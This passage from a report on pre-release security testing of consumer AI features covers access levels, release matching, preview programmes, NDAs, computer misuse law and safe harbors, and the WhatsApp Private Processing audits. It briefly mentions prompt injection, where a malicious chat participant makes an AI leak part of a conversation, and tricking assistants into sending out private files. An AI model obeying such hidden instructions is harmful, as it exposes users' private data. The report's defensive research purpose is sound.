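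*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), published later that year, treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but also listed its advantages: it carries less risk than deeper access, works whatever the system's internal design, and produces evidence about the specific system under audit. The paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong for consumer features, because a company can give different users different settings on the same day. Still, a tester who buys the product is testing something that customers have.

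A later paper, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), proposes three levels of access that companies could provide, the highest of which includes white-box access and more than 20 business days of testing. White-box methods had proved the most useful for finding harmful behaviour and vulnerabilities in open-source models, but outside evaluators had not yet piloted them on closed ones. Brundage and colleagues report a small step towards deeper access, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried OpenMined software that runs an evaluation inside an enclave to protect both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that were not in production.

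For consumer features, source code and design documents are probably more useful to a reviewer than model weights. Of the six claims in the table, only the one about filtering depends mainly on a trained model. The others depend on storage, permissions and network traffic. This may make access easier to negotiate, because a company can show a reviewer how an app stores notes without handing over its most valuable model.

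### Release match

Release match is the degree to which the version a reviewer tested is the one customers get.

For software on the device, hashes can show whether the released build is the one that was tested. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A tester computes the hash of the build and publishes it in the report. When the product ships, anyone can compute the hash of the released file and compare the two.

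If the hashes are equal, the program tested is the program shipped. A mismatch shows only that something has changed, because correcting a spelling mistake alters a hash as thoroughly as removing a security check. Companies nearly always change something between a preview and a release, so one hash for a whole product will rarely match. Separate hashes for the parts that enforce the claim, such as the encryption code, are more useful, along with a list of changes to the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certification name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, and define in advance which changes require a new review.

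A matching hash does not cover settings that the product downloads later. According to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*, Chrome fetches a configuration file every 30 minutes and at startup. The file can turn features on or off, and Chrome assigns each browser to test groups partly at random, so two people with identical copies of the program can have different features. Windows also activates some features gradually in versions already released, according to Microsoft's *Windows configuration updates*. A tester therefore has to record the settings as well as the hash. This is easier in Chrome because users can set most of these features by hand.

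Confirming that the tested software matches the release is harder when the software runs on a server. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of tracking and profiling by AI assistants in browsers, lists Perplexity's extension as version 1.0.21 and as server-side. That version number identifies only the part in the browser, and the company could replace the software on its servers without changing the number. A tester cannot compute the hash of a file on the company's server, so confirming the match depends on attestation and a transparency log. Outsiders also need permission to inspect what is in the log. When Apple previewed a new Siri in summer 2026, the company had not yet opened the new cloud arrangement behind the assistant to outside inspection, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

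### How a preview can leave a claim untested

Researchers testing a preview often have to choose between an early build and one that matches the released product. Microsoft's *Improving your Windows Insider experience* (2026) describes the options for Windows. In the Experimental channel, features may change, arrive late or never ship, and the earliest builds do not correspond to any retail version. The Beta channel has what Microsoft plans to ship in the coming weeks. Release Preview has production builds, but only in the days before broad release. A researcher who starts early may therefore spend months on a feature that never ships, while one who waits for a production build has only days to test it. Microsoft's *What's coming for the Windows Insider Program in 2022* (2022) had already told testers not to match builds from one channel to any specific release, and said that the company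 had intentionally disabled some features in the builds it sent out.

Companies also add protections during a preview. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in a user's apps, and said that more detailed security and privacy controls would follow before broad release. At first, turning on the feature let agents read and write in six of the user's folders, including Documents and Pictures. From build 26100.7344, Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests access to those files, and the user can give each agent different permissions. This is an improvement, but a test of the earlier build no longer describes the product. Anyone who had found a way around the old permissions would have to start again, and the new consent step would have had less testing than the rest.

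When a company turns features on gradually from a server, testers with the same build may also have different features. Microsoft's testers complained that they would read about a new feature, update their PCs and not find it. In April 2026 Microsoft ended these gradual rollouts in the Beta channel, although it may still test small variations within a feature. It also gave users in the Experimental channel a page of switches for new features. The page initially focuses on visible features and may leave out bug fixes and system improvements, which a security researcher would often care about most.

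A preview can keep out capable people by requiring particular hardware, as Recall's probably did, or by letting the company choose who takes part. In its 2025 announcement, Microsoft said that developers would soon get the Windows agent platform and its security controls in a private preview. These developers can give good feedback on whether their apps work, but a company choosing partners for that purpose has little reason to look for people who would spend a month attacking the boundary between two accounts.

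The time available has to cover both testing and the company's response. Magid reported the Siri behaviour in February 2025 and got Apple's final position in July. A two-month preview would have ended before Apple decided whether there was anything to fix. The 20 business days in *Expanding External Access* are for evaluation alone, so a company that wants to fix what testers find needs a longer period before release.

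Some security claims are too vague to test, whatever access a researcher has. Microsoft says in its announcement that the agent workspace limits what an agent can see of the user's desktop activity, but not by how much. It also claims that an agent "has no ability to make changes to your device without your intervention", which a single experiment could refute. Microsoft also committed in advance to defending the workspace's boundaries under its usual criteria for security fixes. That commitment is useful after the argument over what Recall's boundary covered, because testers now know that at least some successful attacks would count as vulnerabilities.

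### The case for staged previews

Staged previews are still useful. A flaw that reaches a few thousand volunteers does less harm than one that reaches every customer, and volunteers are more likely to know that they are using unfinished software. Server-controlled settings make it harder to match a preview to the released version, but they also protect people. In Google's example, if a networking feature comes under attack, engineers can switch it off through Chrome's configuration file far faster than they could get a new version to billions of users.

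Previews are also good at finding ordinary faults. In the Copilot Actions preview, some PCs would not sleep while the agent had a conversation open, and some company-managed computers kept profiles from agent accounts after the agent had finished. A specialist hired to attack the agent might well have missed both. When Anthropic previewed Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, in August 2025, it argued that internal testing cannot reproduce the full range of requests people make and websites they visit. It planned to use what it learned about attacks to strengthen the agent before releasing it more widely.

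The design can also still change during a preview. For example, Copilot Actions gained its consent step while the feature was available only to volunteers. A preview works best as a complement to a security review, because ordinary use and deliberate attack tend to expose different faults.

### An invented example: notes that stay on the phone

Suppose a company announces a phone app that records meetings, transcribes them and answers questions about them. The company promises that everything stays on the device. It is unclear whether "everything" includes crash reports, backups and the questions people type, so a reviewer asks for a stricter version. The company then agrees to claim that no recording, transcript, summary or question, and nothing derived from them, leaves the phone unless the user shares it.

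At a supervised demo, an engineer puts a phone in airplane mode, records a five-minute conversation and gets a good summary. This shows that this build can summarise a short recording without a network connection. As the Siri case showed, it does not show what the app sends when it is online.

A public preview allows a much better test. A researcher installs the app on their own phone, sends its traffic through a proxy, and reads out distinctive phrases in test meetings. In the second week, the researcher records a 50-minute meeting, and one of the phrases appears in an upload to the company. This result is enough to prove the claim false for that build, without any further access.

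Suppose no phrase turns up, but certificate pinning keeps about 5 kilobytes of traffic a day unreadable. An hour of speech is roughly 7 megabytes as heavily compressed audio and perhaps 20 kilobytes as a compressed transcript. The app cannot have sent the recording during a two-week test, but it could have sent the transcript in pieces over four or five days, or a 300-word summary in one day. The researcher can report that no full recording left this model of phone under whatever settings the company chose for the preview.

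With a debug build, design documents and the server software, the researcher can look for behaviour that the preview never triggered. According to the documents, if the phone runs short of memory during a long meeting, the app sends the audio to a server for transcription. A server setting controls this fallback, and the company kept it off throughout the preview. The server software contains a function for receiving audio, which an app that keeps everything on the phone would not need. The researcher turns the setting on in the debug build, records for an hour and watches the app upload the audio. Nobody in the public preview could have seen this, however carefully they captured traffic, but the company could turn the fallback on for every customer after release without changing the app's hash.

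If the company then removes the fallback, the researcher can examine the code again and report that it appears to have no way to send notes to the company under any setting. The debug build has extra logging and no certificate pinning, and customers will not install it, so the researcher has to repeat the main tests on the release build. The researcher also has to publish the release build's hash, and the result holds only until the next update.

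## How do confidentiality agreements, contracts and law limit outside testing?

In the invented example, the researcher obtained a debug build, design documents and server software, and published the result. A real company would probably hand over such material only under a contract that could forbid publication.

Contracts and laws restrict outside testers in four main ways. A duty of secrecy bars testers from telling others what they saw. A right of approval lets the company decide what they may publish, or when. A ban on reverse engineering bars them from examining the finished software to work out how it operates, and some licences also ban public reviews. People who test without permission risk a lawsuit or prosecution. A company can lift one of these restrictions and keep the others.

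### Duties of secrecy

Under Apple's (2024) beta programme agreement, almost everything about unreleased software is confidential, including its "nature and existence, features, functionality, and screen shots". Participants may not publish any of this and must take reasonable care that other people do not see the software. They may discuss it with other testers of the same version, but only in Apple's own forum. Read literally, these terms would bar a tester from warning the public that a beta assistant was uploading private messages.

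Apple's beta agreement has a confidentiality exception for information that Apple generally makes available to the public. Testers can repeat what Apple said about a feature on stage, but the exception does not cover a flaw that only the tester knows about. The licence to use the beta expires when the finished product ships, but the confidentiality clauses have no end date.

Apple evidently does not enforce the confidentiality clause against everyone, since technology sites publish screenshots of its betas every summer. But a researcher whose findings would embarrass Apple cannot count on the same tolerance. The agreement exempts information that a tester develops independently, so the researcher could find the same flaw again in the released product, but by then customers have the feature.

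Microsoft treats public and private previews differently. In the Windows 10 period, OnMSFT's *Microsoft simplifies Windows Insider Program Agreement Terms* reported that the company had removed the confidentiality terms from its agreement with volunteer testers, presumably because anyone could get the builds. This probably helps explain why journalists could write freely about the Recall preview. Private previews are still confidential. Microsoft's *Lesson Crafter Private Preview*, for a Minecraft Education service, required participants to keep secret anything that a reasonable person should understand to be confidential, which would almost certainly include an unfixed security flaw.

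Secrecy agreements can also limit whom a tester can ask for help. Apple's terms for borrowing a pre-release Vision Pro headset let each participating developer involve no more than ten named colleagues, each under their own secrecy agreement. Ten people could be enough for a small software company, but a researcher who needed advice from a cryptographer at another university would first need Apple's permission.

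### Apple's research iPhone and the 90-day deadline

In July 2020 Apple began lending researchers a modified iPhone, the Security Research Device. According to MacRumors' *Apple Launches Security Research Device Program* (2020), the phone offered shell access (a command line for controlling the operating system directly) and could run any tool, but otherwise behaved much like a standard iPhone. Researchers who used it for any part of their work on a vulnerability had to report the vulnerability promptly. Apple would then give them a publication date, usually the day it released the fix, and they could not discuss the vulnerability with others before then.

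These terms conflicted with the policy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in many companies' software. The team gave each company 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the details whether or not a fix existed. If Apple chose a later date, the team would have to break either its own policy or Apple's rules. Ben Hawkes, who led Project Zero, wrote that the team would probably be unable to use the device, and that the restrictions seemed designed to exclude researchers with a 90-day policy. ZDNet reporter Cimpanu (2020) wrote that the security firm ZecOps, the researcher axi0mX, and Will Strafach, who ran the mobile security company Guardian, also planned to stay out.

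The critics objected mainly to the lack of a deadline. One iPhone specialist told IT Pro that a participant could be "under NDA essentially forever" (*Apple’s new iPhone bug-hunting scheme branded a “poison pill”*). Apple's rules might also in effect cover everything a participant found, because a researcher with the device on loan would struggle to prove that they had discovered a particular flaw without it. Apple answered that it would work in good faith to fix each flaw as soon as practical. Some observers were satisfied with this, including the security analyst Rich Mogull, who thought the requirements reasonable on the whole.

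Apple's promise may well have been sincere, but it gave researchers no remedy if a fix took two years. Project Zero's record also suggests that companies can usually meet a deadline. Sophos reported around 2020 that companies had met the deadline for 97.7% of the flaws the team reported. This doesn't prove that the deadline caused the fixes, and Project Zero mostly deals with large companies, which have more engineers than most. US-CERT, a government response team, chose a deadline of 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, chose 120.

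Tying publication to a fix is also a problem if the company decides there is nothing to fix, as Microsoft did with Hagenah's report on Recall. Hagenah was free to publish anyway. Under terms like Apple's in 2020, he would have had to wait for the company to set a date, and it had little reason to set one.

Applications for the latest round of Apple's programme closed on October 30, 2026. Apple now offers participants software previews and "security beta projects" along with the phone. The programme is one of the few known ways for outside researchers to get deep access to consumer software before release. The phone is still a 12-month loan, and participants must still report promptly. The programme's public page no longer mentions a publication date. Apple may have dropped that rule or moved it to the responsibilities that participants must acknowledge after acceptance.

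Apple's bug bounty has a similar rule. Under its *Terms and Conditions*, a researcher who wants an award must not tell anyone else about a vulnerability until Apple has released an update and published a security advisory. Apple again sets itself no deadline. The main penalty for publishing early is losing the award, which doesn't apply if Apple has rejected the report. A researcher who can do without the money therefore has more freedom than one who has signed an NDA.

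### Early access to Sora

On November 26, 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, gave the public access without permission by posting a working connection to it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI suspended access for all testers the same day. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the leak was much less serious than the loss of the model itself would have been, because outsiders could only send requests to OpenAI's servers.

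The group's main complaint was that hundreds of artists had tested the tool and given feedback without pay, while OpenAI would choose a few of them, through a competition, to have their films screened. But the group also wrote in its letter, reproduced in Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction, that "every output needs to be approved by the OpenAI team before sharing". It concluded that the programme was more about publicity than about expression and critique.

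OpenAI rejected the accusations. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said participation was voluntary and testers only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private during development. It credited the artists with helping to prioritise new features and safeguards. In this reply, OpenAI did not directly address the claim about approval. The contract would settle the point, but the public accounts are based on the letter and OpenAI's statement.

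If the artists described the rule correctly, it would have distorted the public's view of Sora even if every tester was honest. Suppose a tester made 100 videos, 30 of which had obvious faults, and OpenAI approved only the 20 best. The public would see 20 good videos and could not estimate how often the tool failed. A security review under the same rule would have the same problem, because a company could approve reports of failed attacks and withhold reports of successful ones.

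Nobody had hired the artists to review Sora's security, and most of them were probably not trying to, though the group said its members included "red teamers", people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Still, a company could say that hundreds of outsiders had tested a product before launch, even if none of them was free to publish a failure.

### Bans on reverse engineering and on publishing results

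A standard clause in software licences forbids much of the work needed to test an encryption claim. Apple's beta agreement bars testers from trying to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble, decrypt" its software, except where the law overrides the ban. Microsoft's licence for a private preview of Windows Admin Center, a tool for managing servers, has a similar clause. A tester who obeys such a clause has something close to black-box access, able to watch what the program does but not to take it apart.

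Apple removes this obstacle for some researchers. Under its bounty terms, people who take part in good faith and report what they find, or intend to, do not breach the licence by decompiling or modifying Apple's software. This matters because work such as Magid's on Siri depends on changing a program while it runs. But the exemption covers only reverse engineering, so a beta tester would still be bound by confidentiality. It also applies only to researchers who have kept to the other bounty terms, so someone who published before Apple's advisory might lose both the protection and the bounty, although the wording is open to interpretation.

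Some licences forbid people to publish their opinion of a product. Gizmodo found such a clause in Apple's developer agreement around the time of iOS 12. Apple let developers discuss technical information from its annual conference, but not post screenshots of the unreleased software or "write public reviews" of it. A security assessment of a beta would arguably count as a review.

Bans on automated use can also limit outside testing of AI services that run on a company's servers. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, warn that companies' terms often prohibit "automatic data collection", and that broad readings of such terms deter researchers. Testing a filter takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, too many to type by hand. A researcher who sends them with a script may break the terms even if each request would have been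 acceptable on its own.

### Computer misuse law and copyright in the United States

A tester who breaches a contract can lose money or an account, but unauthorised access to a computer can also be a crime. The main statute in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. It poses little threat to somebody who examines software on their own laptop. The risk grows when a test reaches the company's servers, which it must do to check claims about deletion or about which administrators can read users' messages.

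In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice reduced the criminal risk to researchers by telling federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). It defined such research as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must also try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make products or their users safer. The department has since archived the announcement with a warning that it may be outdated, but this alone does not mean the policy has changed.

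The Justice Department's charging policy guides prosecutors but does not amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* noted that the policy does not give researchers firm protection, because companies can still sue under the Act and states have their own computer crime laws. The policy may also leave out some AI research. Tricking an assistant into sending out private files tests for a security flaw in the ordinary sense, but checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, has urged the department to extend the policy to good-faith AI research.

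Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, even on devices they own. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one of them covers good-faith security research.

In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including bias as well as security. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Copyright Office refused because the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. That seems right for hosted models, since permission to break a digital lock doesn't help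 a researcher whose account the company has closed.

On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing Section 1201 exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, confirms that this includes the security research exemption. If the Librarian of Congress agrees, that exemption will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office is also taking comments on ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions, with the first deadline on December 7, 2026 and the last on March 22, 2027. None of the six classes Gayed names is about AI research.

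If the exemption is renewed, researchers could continue to break locks on devices they have lawfully acquired. The exemption does not release them from contracts, so any NDA they signed as beta testers would still bind them.

### The United Kingdom and Portugal

British law protects people who study software they have a right to use more than people who test servers. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets a lawful user observe, study and test how a program works while running it, and a contract cannot take that right away. The right does not cover decompiling the program for a security review or publishing secrets. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence even if it does no damage, and Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, as security minister, said the government was looking at adding one for researchers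 who meet certain safeguards.

That same month Portugal adopted such a rule, which exempts researchers from punishment if they look for vulnerabilities to improve security, go no further than they need to, and promptly report what they find. Unlike the American policy, this exemption is part of the criminal law, so prosecutors cannot withdraw it by issuing a memo.

### Safe harbors for AI research

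A safe harbor is a company's promise, or a rule of law, that good-faith research will not be punished. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for one. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), they reasoned that company promises, established disclosure rules and Justice Department policy protect people who test ordinary software, while people who test the safety of AI models have no comparable protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) described the threat as mostly implicit. Researchers who expect to lose their accounts for demonstrating a flaw can be deterred without a lawsuit.

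In July 2023 several AI companies told the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and reported in February 2025 that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but their terms prohibited much safety research, including attempts to get around a model's restrictions.

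On January 20, 2026, HackerOne published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can make to outside researchers. It builds on a 2022 version for traditional software that many organisations have adopted (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that signs up recognises good-faith AI research as authorised. According to CyberScoop, it also commits to "refraining from legal action" and to supporting researchers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne says the promise covers subjects including unintended outputs and ways around safety restrictions.

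Each company decides whether to accept the AI text, the older one or both, and those that accept can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. Researchers therefore have to check each company separately. Stanford HAI's comparison predates the framework by almost a year, so it doesn't show how many of the seven developers have since changed their terms.

A safe harbor protects people who test something they can already use, but it does not oblige a company to give anyone access to an unreleased feature. A promise not to sue over testing also does not necessarily release a researcher from a secrecy agreement they have signed.

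### What secrecy protects, and how long it needs to last

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Attackers can use details of an unfixed flaw against the volunteers running the preview, who may number in the thousands. Source code and design documents can contain trade secrets unrelated to the claim under test. News of an unannounced product can help competitors and move the company's share price, so testers could trade on it. If companies could not protect this information, they would probably invite fewer outside testers.

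These reasons justify different terms, most of which can expire:

| Reason for secrecy | Term that can block a review | Narrower term |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use an unfixed flaw | Silence until the company releases a fix | Silence until a fix or a fixed deadline, whichever comes first |
| Code and designs contain trade secrets | Everything about the product is confidential | Secrecy for listed documents and code, with findings excluded |
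| The product is unannounced | Secrecy that continues after release | An embargo that ends at the announcement, or on a set date if there is none |
| A report might reveal any of these by mistake | Company approval of everything published | A short period in which the company can ask for specific deletions |

Some confidentiality terms already have an end date. Microsoft requires testers to keep private previews of its server operating systems confidential for five years. That period starts at the tester's first use or the commercial release, whichever comes first. Testers know when the duty ends, but five years is far too long to keep a security finding confidential. If the same clause had applied to Recall's November 2024 preview, testers would have had to stay silent until late 2029.

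Even a 90-day disclosure deadline can be too long when a launch is close. Suppose a preview opens 60 days before general release and a tester reports a serious flaw on day 30. The deadline falls on day 120, so customers could use the feature for two months without knowing about the flaw. If secrecy ended at general release instead, the company could fix the flaw, postpone the launch, or ship knowing that the tester might publish. Shipping would put customers at real risk from attackers who read the report, but the company would be the one deciding to release a feature with a known flaw.

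Project Zero's disclosure policy offers a compromise. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* describes a rule that gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details, with another 30 for users to install the update if the company fixes it in time. Since July 2025, the team has also announced the company, product, filing date and deadline within a week of each report, but not the technical details. A pre-launch tester with the same right could tell customers on release day that a report was still open, without giving attackers those details.

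## What have paid audits found before launch?

Paid auditors usually accept secrecy terms in return for access to code and servers that volunteer testers don't get. The fullest public record of this work comes from WhatsApp. In early 2025, Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine Private Processing, the system that lets WhatsApp's AI features work on private messages. Trail of Bits reported 28 problems and NCC Group reported 21. Some of these could have let Meta employees read messages that the company said nobody outside the chat could read. Meta fixed most of the serious problems before launching the first feature.

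### How a message reaches Meta's AI

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers normally cannot read them. But a language model has to read messages to summarise them, and large models usually run on servers because phones lack the computing power. Private Processing therefore sends the messages to enclaves in Meta's data centres. When Meta announced the system on April 29, 2025, it promised that "no one — including Meta and WhatsApp" could access the messages there. A request for a summary goes through six steps:

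1. The phone gets an anonymous credential from Meta. The credential proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user, but the cryptography keeps Meta from telling which one.
2. The phone connects through a relay run by Fastly, an internet services company. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. Meta's gateway, the next stop, does not see the address.
3. The gateway passes the connection to the Orchestrator, a program in an enclave on an AMD processor. The Orchestrator sends the phone an attestation of its software, along with a proof, signed by the internet company Cloudflare, that a transparency log lists the same version.
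4. If the phone accepts both, it encrypts the messages so that only the Orchestrator can read them. It sends text and the senders' display names, but no photos or recordings.
5. The Orchestrator passes the messages to a second enclave, where a language model on an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) writes the summary. A model in a third enclave checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards.
6. The summary returns to the phone by the same route. The enclaves are supposed to keep no copy of the messages.

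The phone checks only the Orchestrator and relies on it to check the other two enclaves.

Meta gave NCC Group seven promises to assess. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, the firm's report, reached a separate conclusion on each, on the condition that Meta properly fixed the problems they had found:

| Promise | What it depends on | NCC Group's conclusion |
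|---|---|---|
| Only the user can start a request | The WhatsApp app | Confirmed from the app's source code |
| Meta cannot read the messages | Encryption, the AMD enclaves and the NVIDIA GPUs | Confirmed for the software; hardware attacks infeasible if the logs identify Meta's machines |
| The service keeps nothing afterwards | The enclave software and temporary encryption keys | Confirmed |
| Nobody can single out one user | Fastly's relay, the anonymous credentials, and keys that are the same for everyone | True if Meta does not collude with Fastly or Cloudflare |
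| Nobody can use the messages for another purpose | Enclave settings and limits on what the enclaves can log | No way around it found in the source code |
| A phone refuses to send data to an altered system | Attestation, and so AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware | Depends on fairly new technology with an "imperfect" record |
| Outside researchers can verify all this | Cloudflare's log and the software Meta publishes | Would need open source code and attestation for every component |

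### What the auditors had to work with

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, reported the other audit, by Trail of Bits. Both teams had far more access than the outside researchers who tested Recall or Siri:

| | Hess and colleagues (Trail of Bits) | Bakos Lang and colleagues (NCC Group) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus five engineer-days to check fixes | 115 person-days, including checks of fixes |
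| Code | Full source code | Snapshots of two Meta code repositories from the start of the review |
| Test systems | Working enclaves on Meta's internal network, which the team could also run under altered host software | Systems in development environments |
| Help from Meta | Design documents, Meta's own analysis of likely attacks, weekly meetings and a group chat | A dedicated group chat |
| Left out | Physical attacks, other companies' software, hostile instructions in messages | Other companies' services, and the software libraries the code relies on |

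Trail of Bits' web page for the audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists the effort as 12 weeks, the combined working time of six consultants. That is about 60 person-days, roughly half of NCC Group's effort. The consultants' main review took four weeks in February 2025.

### Three serious flaws

Trail of Bits rated eight of its 28 findings as high severity. One arose because the fingerprint in an attestation covers only what a machine has loaded when the processor computes the fingerprint, and Meta's enclaves read some of their settings afterwards. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run unapproved code inside an enclave, and the phone would still have received a valid attestation. Such code could have recorded every message, Trail of Bits explained in an April 2026 post, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. That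 would have broken the promise that Meta cannot read them. Meta now restricts the settings that the enclaves accept.

Testing from a phone would not have revealed the gap, because a compromised enclave could have returned the same attestation and equally good summaries. A researcher with a copy of the enclave software might have noticed the gap, but Meta had not published a copy at the time of the audit.

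Another high-severity finding concerned the GPUs, which must keep messages private because the language model processes them there. In the design Meta described to the auditors, the Orchestrator verifies an attestation from each GPU, but Hess and colleagues found that the software did not do this. The check was supposed to happen between Meta's own servers, so nobody watching a phone's traffic could have seen that it was missing. A reviewer with only the design documents would probably have believed it was there. Meta later resolved this finding too.

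Both firms found that Meta could have worked out who was asking for a summary. The phone encrypts part of each request with a public key, which it originally got from Meta. If Meta had given one user a different key from everybody else's, it could have recognised that person's requests despite the relay. The user would not have noticed, because the keys look alike. Meta fixed this by having phones get the key from a third party.

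Outsiders would have had a better chance of finding the problem with the app's keys than of finding the other two. Anyone can take apart an app and look for where it gets its keys, but only after the company has released it. Bakos Lang and colleagues also noted that checking the app's behaviour this way would take significant work.

### Two teams, different findings

The press comparison in heise's *Writing Help* credits Trail of Bits with finding the problems with the settings and the GPUs, and NCC Group with finding unnecessary network connections in the enclaves that a compromised host machine could have used to extract private data. Both teams were skilled and had the source code, yet each reported serious problems that the other apparently did not. A single audit would probably have missed some of them.

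Part of the difference came from scope. Trail of Bits excluded prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the AI in text it will read. NCC Group examined it and found that a malicious chat participant could make part of the conversation leak. If Meta had hired only Trail of Bits, readers of the firm's long, critical report might not have noticed that nobody had tested for prompt injection.

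The firms also judged severity differently. NCC Group's high-severity finding, which it listed among its three most notable, was that an attacker could keep running an old version of the enclave software with known flaws, because that version's proof from the transparency log never expired. Trail of Bits also noted that log entries did not expire, which appears to be the same gap, but rated it as only informational. Counts of "high-severity" flaws from different firms are therefore hard to compare. Trail of Bits' own high-severity finding was that an attacker who compromised an enclave once could go on reusing its attestation. heise combines the two firms' high-severity findings when it says that both audits criticised the lack of a check that the enclave software was up to date.

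### What Meta fixed before launch

Trail of Bits found that Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 findings completely and four partly, and had left eight open. NCC Group considered 16 of its 21 findings fixed and rated none of the other five above low risk. Meta postponed one of those five because of planned development and accepted the risk of the other four.

The opening of Trail of Bits' 2026 post says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the firm's audit report lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. One is that outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave software from public source code to confirm what it contains. The other is that phones accepted an attestation from any suitable AMD processor, whoever owned it. Researchers have extracted the secret keys of some of these processors, and an attacker could use such a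 key to fake an attestation.

Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, which helps outsiders detect unauthorised ones. Meta considers this protection sufficient for now, but says only a planned design will fully resolve the issue. NCC Group's favourable conclusion about hardware attacks also assumes that the logs identify Meta's machines, so both audits depend on the same unfinished work.

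Some of the open findings also bear on Meta's main promise. Hess and colleagues found that when certain errors occurred, the WhatsApp app could record the enclave's response in logs that some Meta engineers can read. They warned that these responses might be sensitive, and Meta's documents said it would keep such logs for 30 to 90 days. The auditors rated the problem low severity. Meta left it open, replying that it continuously works to detect accidental logging and relies on code review and limited data collection. Those measures may be adequate, but code review can't guarantee that "no one can access them," as Meta promises.

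The audit report also contradicts itself in one place. Its summary describes three problems with the transparency log as resolved, but its table of findings lists one of them, a low-severity problem, as unresolved.

### When the public could read the reports

Trail of Bits gave Meta a full draft on March 4, 2025, and checked Meta's fixes twice, in April and May. It delivered its first report on the fixes on April 28, the day before Meta announced Private Processing. Meta said in the announcement that outside experts had helped audit the system, but not that they had found eight high-severity problems. The omission harmed no one because nobody could use the system yet, but readers could not tell how much fixing the design had needed.

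WhatsApp began offering message summaries in late June, about a month after the second round of checks. Trail of Bits dated its final report August 26, 175 days after the draft. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the web page for the other audit, is dated August 27. A heise article on the release of Writing Help, a second WhatsApp feature that uses Private Processing, describes both reports as published in parallel. Both appear to have been published in late August 2025, although Trail of Bits called its audit "now-public" in April 2026, which could suggest a later release.

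For about two months, the first users of message summaries had only Meta's assurance that the system was secure. Meta needed part of the time since March to fix the flaws, and publishing them earlier could have helped attackers. Neither reason explains the delay in publishing after launch, since the auditors had already checked the fixes by then.

The reports also came out alongside Writing Help, a feature that neither mainly covers. NCC Group assessed the summarisation service, and Trail of Bits' code review concentrated on the apps and server programs that produce summaries. Writing Help relies on the same enclaves and relay, so much of the work applies to it too. But someone who read in the press that two firms had audited Writing Help's privacy system could easily have assumed that they had examined Writing Help itself.

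### The code that shipped and the companies outside the audit

NCC Group examined code from around late January 2025, five months before launch, when Meta was still developing the system. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that the code at launch might differ from what they had reviewed. Later checks of individual fixes reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a change elsewhere in the code can create a new flaw. Trail of Bits recommended further reviews as the system matured, including one of the GPU attestation system once Meta finished it.

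The transparency log can show readers of either report that Meta has changed the enclave software since the audit, but not whether the change mattered.

Both firms also left out other companies' systems. NCC Group did not review how Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA manage their keys or control access to them. The promises depend on these companies. For example, if Fastly shared its records with Meta, the two could match requests to users, and the relay would no longer protect anyone's identity. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. They think users ultimately depend on the two companies' fear that such collusion would damage their reputations if discovered.

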